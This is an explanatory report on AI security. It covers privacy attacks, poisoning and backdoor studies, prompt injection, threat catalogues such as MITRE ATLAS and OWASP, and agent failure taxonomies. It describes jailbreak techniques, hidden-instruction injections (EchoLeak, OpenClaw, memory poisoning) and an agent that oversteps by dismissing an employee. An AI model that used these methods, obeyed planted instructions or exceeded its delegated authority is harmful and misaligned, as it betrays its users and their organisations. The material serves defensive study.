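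Researchers define success at *membership inference* through a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a record from the training set or from similar data outside it. The attacker sees the record, queries the model and guesses where the record came from. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of outside records that the attacker wrongly calls members. The usual measure is the difference:

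advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

If the attacker says "member" for 70 of 100 training records and 40 of 100 outside records, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Random guessing would score about zero. One of the simplest attacks works because training lowers a model's loss on the training records. The attacker calls a record a member if its loss is below the average for training records.

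An attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, can be low even when the leak is serious. An attacker who identifies 5% of members and never mistakes a non-member for a member has an advantage of 0.05. An attacker with a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 50% has the same advantage, but only the first can be confident about any individual. Developers should therefore also check how many members an attacker finds at a very low false positive rate.

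*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the result of training, usually by adding noise. In its basic form, it guarantees that an attacker's true positive rate is at most e^ε times their false positive rate. Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the limit in evasion. With ε = 1, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of members. Organisations often choose much larger values to keep their results accurate. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. At that setting the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, because e^19.61 is more than 300 million. The real protection may be far better than this worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also testing it with actual attacks. Differential privacy protects only the training data and gives no guarantee against model extraction.

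### Attacks on generative models

Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks all have counterparts in generative AI. In *supply-chain attacks*, the counterpart of poisoning, the attacker plants material in data that developers will collect, or publishes a backdoored model for others to build on. Prompt attacks are newer, and most exploit the mixing of instructions and data.

Let s be the developer's system prompt, u the user's message and r any material the application retrieves, such as a web page. The model receives all three joined together and produces an output g(s + u + r). In a *direct prompting attack*, the attacker is the user and chooses u. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who controls part of r, and the user is often the victim. In both cases, the attacker looks for text that makes the output likely to serve their purpose. The hidden line in the CV is part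 of r, because the recruiter is the user.

Vassilev and colleagues use the term *direct prompt injection* only when the user's text competes with more trusted instructions, such as a system prompt. A *jailbreak* is a direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. Persuading a model with no system prompt to give a forbidden answer is therefore a jailbreak but not a direct prompt injection.

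Many jailbreaks set two of the model's training goals against each other, for example by telling it to begin with an enthusiastic "yes", which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language or a simple code. Attackers can also use an algorithm to find a string of characters that makes the model start its answer with "Sure". This is much the same calculation as an evasion attack on images, but it changes characters instead of pixels. Direct prompting can also reveal secrets such as hidden prompts. For some models, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts tested.

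An attacker who can only plant text in a web page or e-mail may still do a lot of damage. Researchers have used this method, indirect injection, to make a model run a slow background task before answering and summarise sources falsely. A message could also contain instructions for an e-mail assistant to forward it to everyone in the user's address book, and so spread like a computer worm.

*Misuse* is the one goal that NIST lists only for generative systems. The attacker wants the model to work well, but for a purpose that its owner has tried to block. Jailbreaking is the usual method, but people who can alter the model's parameters can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Listing misuse separately is useful because the people harmed may have no connection with the system, and a team that thinks only about its own data and users could overlook them. NIST could instead have put misuse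 under integrity, since the system fails to do what its owner intended.

### A share of the data or a number of documents?

The way researchers describe an attacker's capability can change their conclusions. Nelson and colleagues assumed that a spammer controlled 1% of the training messages, and later work on language models assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage becomes an enormous amount of material. If attackers must control a fixed percentage, poisoning looks less practical as models grow.

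In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents to poison a model. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each data set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

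Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The goal was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the *perplexity* of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they considered an increase of more than 50 a successful attack.

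The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training tokens, as was previously assumed, an attacker would have needed roughly 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

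Other experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, although the attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same training steps. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

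An attacker who can get a few hundred pages into a web-sized data set may be enough of a threat, and a larger data set offers more places to put them. A threat model that dismisses poisoning because nobody could control 0.1% of the data is therefore based on the wrong quantity, the share of poisoned pages rather than their number.

The experiments do not establish that anyone could poison a commercial model this way. The largest model was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues did not put the pre-trained models through realistic safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an agent sabotage a particular kind of task might take many more examples. They also did not test whether developers' data filters would have removed the poisoned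 documents. Pages that end in random tokens seem fairly easy to catch, but an attacker with a different aim could write more natural ones.

### Do real attackers fit the categories?

Practical experience suggests that these schemes describe attacks in research papers better than attacks by criminals. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than solving an optimisation problem. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. According to US prosecutors, one man later used wigs to get fake driving licences accepted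 as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

All of these attacks count as evasion, but the mathematical limit on the size of the change is largely irrelevant to them. A phisher can alter any number of pixels as long as the page still convinces its victims. Similarly, a guarantee against small changes to an image does not cover a disguise such as a wig. The phishing study is weaker evidence about how common sophisticated attacks are, because it covered only pages that had left the detector uncertain. It would have missed an optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

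Researchers also need precise assumptions to compare defences. If one team reports that its model resists 90% of attacks and another reports 60%, the figures mean little unless both models faced attackers with the same knowledge, access and limit on changes. One group of researchers broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and a reader who knows only that a defence "stopped evasion" cannot tell whether it was tested against an attack designed for it. So far, the common vocabulary has only partly made such comparisons possible. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that results in the field are routinely impossible to compare, because papers still use different assumptions and methods and there are few reliable benchmarks.

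A development team can use the axes to write down which attacker it is defending against, such as "a stranger who can upload CVs but cannot see the model". The axes don't show how likely that stranger is to attack, or whether the attack would involve an algorithm or a line of white text, so the team also needs records of what attackers have done.

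## What do the catalogues that security teams consult contain?

Several public catalogues collect such records, but their entries describe different things. An entry in MITRE ATLAS is a technique, something an attacker does at one step of an attack. An entry in the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications is a ranked risk, and one in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a mistake in how a product is built. A team that looked up the hidden line in the applicant's CV would find indirect prompt injection in ATLAS, the top-ranked risk in the OWASP list, and a badly constructed prompt in the CWE.

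### Attacks step by step in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in the same format as ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, traces ATLAS to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS in 2021.

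ATLAS is a matrix in which each column is a *tactic*, a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack, and lists techniques for achieving it. Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, including initial access, persistence (keeping access) and exfiltration. The other two are specific to AI. *AI model access* covers anything from sending queries to having the weights, and *AI attack staging* covers preparations such as training a copy of the model.

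CyberDefenders gives the example of a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model (AI model access), used the answers to build a copy, and searched the copy for inputs it got wrong (AI attack staging). They then used those inputs to make the real model approve resources it should have refused (impact). A defender can ask at each of these steps whether anybody would have noticed. Many companies, for instance, do not log the queries that reach their models.

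Since September 2025, ATLAS has also labelled techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in a research setting, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) or on a realistic system, and *realized* if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The label depends on the strongest evidence available, so a technique that attackers have used once has the same label as one they use every day.

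The catalogue has grown quickly:

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The 2021 figures come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes and the September 2025 figures from its update page. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* takes the November figures from MITRE's change log, and the May figures come from CyberDefenders. MITRE now publishes a release every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so the totals have probably risen since. ATT&CK is still much larger. Its part on company networks alone has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

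These totals depend partly on how finely MITRE divides techniques and on what contributors send in, so their growth does not show that attacks on AI are increasing at the same rate. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and several banks, for the latest round of work. The term "case study" can also mislead, because some cases, including Microsoft's exercise, involved no criminal or victim.

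### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE tried a faster way of adding material in early 2026, when security researchers began finding serious flaws in OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can use a person's files, accounts and messaging services without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", small packages that other people share online. MITRE (2026) published its investigation on 9 February, about two weeks after the first of the four cases it covers.

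In that case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services from a configuration file and take over the agent's environment by typing requests into its chat window. A day later, researchers put a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on a public registry. They exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and its downloads passed 4,000 within an hour.

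In the third case, one click on a web link could give an attacker control of the user's computer, partly by changing the agent's settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation. In the fourth, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The agent treated them as its own control signals, ran a script and added the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts. The attacker could then keep sending it commands.

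MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may exploit trust, configuration and autonomy, rather than only low-level bugs. It identified seven new techniques and described all the techniques involved as "fairly mature". The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques "chokepoints" because attackers depend on them, so defences can usefully be concentrated there. But MITRE had no mitigation yet for configuration changes and listed that entry as under investigation.

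The evidence that these techniques are the "likeliest" is weak. MITRE used maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, but maturity shows only that somebody has made a technique work. Researchers also found all four flaws, so the most common techniques are those they used in four demonstrations over ten days. Criminals might prefer simpler methods, such as using passwords that users have left exposed. The investigation is more convincing as a list of what can go wrong in this kind of agent, and MITRE produced it while people were still deciding whether to install OpenClaw.

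### How OWASP ranks risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes short lists of security priorities for developers. It released the third edition of its list for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

| Rank | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | An input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend |
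| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | A system with too many tools, permissions or too much autonomy acts on a bad output |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | A model, data set or component from elsewhere is unsafe |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model |
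| 7 | Misinformation | A false but credible output influences a decision |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The model reveals its system prompt or other hidden material |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that finds documents for the model is flawed |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place, unbounded consumption from tenth and misinformation from ninth. OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, so it includes the honest engineer's CV. Misinformation doesn't require an attacker either. ATLAS covers only what adversaries do. Neither catalogue has an obvious place for a recruiting model that marks candidates down for career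 breaks, although OWASP mentions biased data as one cause of misinformation.

For this edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' opinions against real incidents for the first time. According to Cyber Security News, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes determined about 75% of the ranking and the incidents about 25%.

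That weighting has a large effect. By number of incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that prompt injection gets 1.0 from the voters and 0.1 from the incidents, while misinformation gets 0.4 and 0.9. With OWASP's weights, the totals are

prompt injection: 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

misinformation: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525

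If votes and incidents counted equally, prompt injection would score 0.55 and misinformation 0.65, and their order would reverse. The list is therefore mainly a summary of expert opinion. A team can use it to decide what to examine first, but rank 1 does not mean that prompt injection is the most likely failure in its own product.

### Causes in the Common Weakness Enumeration

The CWE is organised around mistakes that people can correct. Its entry closest to prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, describes building a prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directions. A member of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE added it to the list that November. A separate entry, CWE-1426, covers software that fails to check what a generative model produces.

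The rest of the entry lists the stages of development at which the mistake can arise, its possible consequences, ways to detect it, partial remedies and vulnerabilities in real products. It also places the weakness under CWE-77, the older category of command injection. MITRE advises developers to repeat every test several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and to test again whenever the model changes.

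One worked example is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The program inserts two identifiers into a prompt, and an attacker adds an instruction to the second one, telling the chatbot to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. A line of ordinary code prevents this by rejecting anything except "CWE-" followed by digits.

This works because a valid identifier has a fixed form, whereas a CV does not, and no simple pattern separates a dangerous sentence from an honest engineer's account of past work. MITRE still rates cleaning user input as highly effective and does not limit that rating to inputs with a fixed form. A second example, about an agent with a secret code in its system prompt, is more useful. MITRE first suggests telling the model never to reveal the code, but then recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt. That recommendation fits David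 C's advice to assume that an attacker may control the output.

Few reports of flaws have cited the entry so far. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, counts 19. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists 17, including one in which an installer from the manufacturer Johnson Controls can load an attacker's file. That flaw has no obvious connection with prompts and looks misfiled.

### One incident in six schemes

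*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's internal data. An outsider with no account could extract some of that data by sending a single e-mail containing hidden instructions, without anyone in the organisation clicking on anything. The attack combined several ways of evading Microsoft's safeguards, including a classifier built to detect such instructions.

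The flaw fits into each of the schemes described so far, but each one leaves out a different part of what happened. Microsoft chose the CWE label in the table, and the other labels follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Label | What the label shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Initial access, execution (indirect prompt injection), defence evasion, collection, exfiltration | The order of the steps, each of which is a chance to stop the attack | The design choice that made it possible |
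| OWASP Top 10 | Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure | How urgent experts consider these risks | How one led to the other |
| CWE | CWE-74, injection | The general kind of mistake | That a language model was involved |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection at deployment, aimed at privacy | What the attacker controlled and wanted | The failure of the safeguards around the model |
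| Siva Kumar and colleagues | No good match; perturbation is the nearest | That the attacker worked through the input | That the input contained instructions |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, after deployment; security vulnerabilities and attacks | Who caused it and when | Almost everything technical |

To prevent similar flaws, an engineer will learn most from the ATLAS and CWE labels together, because ATLAS gives the path of the attack and the CWE gives the mistake behind it. Here, however, the CWE label is disappointing. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-77, command injection, in June 2025, although the AI entry, CWE-1427, had existed for seven months. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the label changed on 20 February 2026 to CWE-74, an even broader category. Anyone who searches for vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 will therefore miss one of the best-known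 cases.

Microsoft may have had a reason. In its notes on CWE-1427, MITRE warns that a different weakness might be needed when a prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". But in the entry's description, MITRE tells developers to treat any outside source as potentially malicious. Careful readers could disagree about whether EchoLeak belongs under CWE-1427.

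### Do different people file an incident in the same way?

They also disagreed about how serious EchoLeak was. Its official record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), contains two scores on the same ten-point scale, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that the attack was easy, needed no click and could expose a lot of confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the database judged that neither was possible.

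In the same record, a June 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation. Aviatrix, a company that sells cloud security, describes the flaw as "exploited in the wild". It also files the flaw partly under a technique in which the user opens a malicious link, which does not fit because the attack needed no click. A team that relied on Aviatrix's page might train its staff to be careful with links, which would not have stopped EchoLeak.

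One incident cannot show how often such disagreements occur. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same reports to several people, have them choose labels independently, and allow for agreement by luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into "injection" and "disclosure" and agree on 80. If each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. But if each labels 90 incidents "disclosure", chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of about −0.11, because it is slightly below what chance would produce.

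OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list gives no such figure for the incidents behind the ranking, although labelling them differently could change the order. Microsoft titles EchoLeak "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" but describes the flaw as "command injection" in the summary. EchoLeak would count towards OWASP's second risk if classified by outcome, and towards the first if classified by cause. If many people who write or classify reports go by outcome, prompt injection will look rare even when it causes much of the damage.

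### How well do the catalogues match practice?

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues examined whether the attacks that researchers study could happen to the systems that companies run. They asked 271 practitioners how their organisations used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. Each attack was possible in at least some of the organisations, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access to models and data than companies usually give outsiders.

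Their earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), described attacks to practitioners and asked whether each was relevant to their work. One possible answer was "I don't understand threat scenario". Such a survey measures concern, and people may be unconcerned because they are safe or because they have misunderstood the danger. The later study asked about actual use, which could help distinguish between these explanations. It suggested that earlier findings of low or moderate concern might partly reflect a small attack surface, since few outsiders had access to companies' models.

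That is reassuring about attacks that require many queries or knowledge of the weights, but less so about language-model assistants. EchoLeak's attacker needed no access to the model, only an e-mail address. A company that now lets an assistant read messages from strangers has a larger attack surface than the answers from 2023 suggest.

OWASP's voters were also giving their opinions, and OWASP has an explanation for why they disagree with the incident data about prompt injection. It argues that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. The number of attacks in a database depends on three things:

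recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone reports

If attackers try 10,000 injections, 0.1% succeed and victims report half of those, the database gains five cases. If employees accidentally expose data 200 times and report half of the leaks, it gains 100. A team that removed its injection defences because the database listed fewer injections than leaks would face all 10,000 attempts unprotected.

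OWASP's explanation is therefore plausible, but the same argument could justify experts' high rating of any risk that rarely appears in databases. Records of blocked attempts would test it. If companies block thousands of injections for every one that succeeds, the voters are probably right. If they block very few, either attackers seldom try or the defences miss most attempts, and investigators would have to look for undetected successes to find out which.

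Problems in some systems are also more likely to be reported than problems in others. Anybody can inspect OpenClaw's code, and researchers who find a striking flaw in a popular product can expect attention. A private company's recruiting tool gets no such scrutiny, and if an applicant manipulates it, the company may never notice or may have no reason to tell anyone. Companies may also fail to notice when someone steals a model by sending it ordinary queries, so criminals may already be using a technique that ATLAS labels only as feasible.

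A team should therefore treat an entry as a reason to check its own system, and give much less weight to a missing entry. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that companies assess ATLAS for threat modelling because, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to box-ticking. Checking a system against every ATLAS technique could also become box-ticking. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft by the project's community, combines the catalogue with data flow diagrams and covers the agent, its messaging connections and the marketplace for skills. The diagrams let its maintainers look for threats in parts of the system that no published attack has reached.

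## Which failure modes appear when an AI system can act?

An agent has more parts than a chatbot, and both attacks and accidents can begin in any of them. Suppose the recruiters replace their scoring tool with an agent that reads applicants' e-mails and CVs, keeps notes on each vacancy, searches the staff database and books interviews. The old tool could only give a bad score, but the agent could also e-mail an employee's salary to a stranger.

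### What memory, tools and other agents add

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on seven design dimensions. Each dimension ranges from rigid to flexible, and more flexible agents are generally less secure.

| Dimension | Least flexible | Most flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data | Any outside data |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Any sensitive data |
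| Workflow | Simple chat | The model chooses the steps |
| Action | Text replies | Changing files, sending messages, running commands |
| Memory | None | Memory that lasts between sessions |
| Tools | None | Any tool, including unfamiliar ones |
| User interface | Text | Interactive web elements |

Once a simple chatbot is in use, an attack can only enter through the user's input and take effect through the model's output. Memory adds another route, because malicious input can be stored and take effect later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve entries from long-term memory without verifying their origin. An agent that saves a sentence from a stranger's CV can therefore retrieve it weeks later along with its own notes.

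Tools let the model's output change things outside the conversation, and the agent uses them with authority someone has delegated to it. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a coding assistant with a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The assistant leaks the token to a less privileged agent when it hands over a task. An attacker who could not open a repository then asks the second agent to make it public. Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own legitimate authority for someone who has none.

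Errors can spread between agents. For example, if several agents share a memory, one can write a false statement there and mislead others that never saw the original source.

### When every step is permitted

The recruiting agent is allowed to look up salaries to suggest an offer, summarise what it finds and e-mail applicants. If it does all three in a row, an applicant could receive the salaries of future colleagues, even though each step was permitted. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, note that individually permitted operations can add up to an unauthorised result. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists a related failure, *side-effect amplification*, in which harmless actions build into a harmful chain as the agent repeats them.

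Checking tools one at a time misses such chains. An agent with ten tools has 90 possible sequences of two different tools and 720 of three. Most of these sequences are harmless, but a team that has approved each tool separately has not checked any of them. The team could instead write a rule about a combination of tools, such as one that stops an agent that has opened the salary records from e-mailing anyone outside the company during the same task.

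### Microsoft's taxonomy of 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Microsoft says the taxonomy draws on failures the team had found in the company's own agents, reviews by other Microsoft groups, and interviews with outside developers. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues call the work a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and the consequences. They looked for failures in five capabilities: autonomy, observing the environment, changing it, memory, and collaboration with other agents. They considered planned systems as well as existing ones, so some entries were predictions.

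The taxonomy classifies 27 failure modes as novel or existing, and as security or safety failures. *Novel* failures occur only in agents, while *existing* ones also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents. *Security* failures compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Safety* failures typically harm users or society.

| | Security | Safety |
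|---|---|---|
| Novel | Takeover of an existing agent; agent injection; impersonation of a trusted agent; multi-agent jailbreaks; agent provisioning poisoning; agent flow manipulation | Harmful content in messages between agents; unfair allocation among users; loss of organisational knowledge; putting the task before people's safety |
| Existing | Memory poisoning and theft; poisoning of a knowledge base; indirect prompt injection; bypass of human approval; compromised tools; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; loss of data provenance | Insufficient transparency and accountability; parasocial relationships; bias amplification; impersonating a user; consent without enough information; hallucinations; misinterpreted instructions |

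Most of the novel security failures require several agents. In *agent injection*, an attacker adds agents to a system, such as ten that all vote the same way in a group that decides by consensus. In *agent provisioning poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the process that creates agents, so that each new one starts with a hidden instruction. In *agent flow manipulation*, the attacker changes the order of work, for example with a prompt that makes an agent end its output with "STOP", which the surrounding software treats as a command to finish early. In a *multi-agent jailbreak*, the agents assemble the forbidden prompt between them, so it never passes whole through a filter that checks incoming messages.

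Although Siva Kumar contributed to both taxonomies, the 2025 grid doesn't follow the 2019 division between attacks and accidents. It lists *excessive agency* as a security failure, but the example involves no attack. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to the whole personnel system, dismisses the employee.

### How one e-mail poisoned an assistant's memory

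Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning on an e-mail assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each message, the assistant could reply, ignore it or notify the user. It could also decide for itself what to store in memory and when to look there.

The attacker first sent an e-mail that looked like a routine question about missing documentation but also asked the assistant to remember to forward its future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The researchers then sent 30 ordinary e-mails, ten of which concerned internal code and required a reply. The assistant forwarded four of those ten conversations to the attacker. In the other six, it replied without checking its memory.

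When the researchers changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before replying, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. Developers might well make the same change to get better-informed replies, and it doesn't look like a security decision. The poisoned assistant still handled unrelated e-mails correctly, so a test of ordinary performance would not have exposed the problem.

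Four successes in ten e-mails are too few for a precise estimate, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The result also comes from one assistant and an old model. Later work still supports the general finding. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports an average success rate of 50.46% for memory poisoning across two agents, and its attacks succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote memory more readily. Existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection.

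Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring outside authentication or validation before the assistant stores anything, and checking each memory before it influences an action. The first recommendation makes the assistant somewhat less convenient than one that learns by itself.

### Seven categories from a year of red teaming

In June 2026 Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy of agentic failure modes. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the revision to the rapid spread of OpenClaw and similar software, the growth of standard connections between models and tools, the arrival of agents that operate a computer through its screen, and twelve months of tests on deployed systems.

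In an *agentic supply chain compromise*, an external component, such as a plugin or a prompt template, contains instructions in ordinary language that change the agent's behaviour. Because these instructions alter no program file, a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss them.

*MCP and plugin abuse* exploits the connections between a model and its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual standard for these connections. Researchers and companies published 99 CVE entries for MCP-related software in 2025. A malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description or override the behaviour of a trusted server connected to the same agent. A poisoned tool description from a public registry would also count as supply chain compromise.

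In *goal hijacking*, an attacker replaces the agent's final goal through instructions that seem to belong to the task, without fully taking over the agent. The recruiting agent might read in a job description that a thorough search means preferring one agency's candidates. In *session context contamination*, information that the attacker supplies early in a long session gradually biases later steps without triggering a safety control at any of them. An early message might describe a rare certificate as standard in the industry, and the agent might then mark down every candidate without it.

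*Inter-agent trust escalation* occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity or more permissions than it has, and the agent that hands out tasks accepts the claim. Microsoft recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically instead of relying on their place in the workflow.

A *computer use agent visual attack* targets agents that work from what is on a screen. The attacker can put instructions in text too small for a person to notice, outside the visible part of a window, or in an image the agent has to interpret.

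*Capability and architecture disclosure* means that an agent reveals its tools, the structure of its system prompt or how its memory works. Such a disclosure is mostly embarrassing for a chatbot, but for an agent it can give a black-box attacker much of the knowledge of a white-box one. Microsoft's testers often obtained this information by asking for it, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on it.

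The testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other kind of failure. Microsoft describes frequency only in words, such as "very high frequency" for approval and "high frequency" for indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning. It gives no counts of systems, attempts or successes, so "high" could mean three attempts in ten or nine in ten. The frequencies also depend on which methods the testers chose, and testers repeat the ones that work. All seven additions are attacks or help attackers, but they come from a year of simulated attacks, so they don't suggest that accidents matter less than Microsoft thought in 2025.

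### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, separately from its list for language-model applications. More than 100 people contributed, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it.

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Text from an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
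| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or agent from elsewhere is unsafe |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs dangerous code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False or malicious content affects later decisions |
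| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies too much on an agent's output |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts against the organisation |

Some names on the list changed late. The draft called ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection", for example. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a finance-industry guide to the list, gives the final name.

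The entries are of different kinds. ASI01 is mainly a way for an attack to start, ASI06 is a place where an attack can persist, and ASI08 is a pattern of spreading, so a single attack can match several entries. This does little harm in a list of priorities, but it makes incidents hard to count by entry.

### Surface, boundary and property

Baek and colleagues deal with this problem by asking several questions about each threat. They reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and described 32 families of threats in the form

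T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

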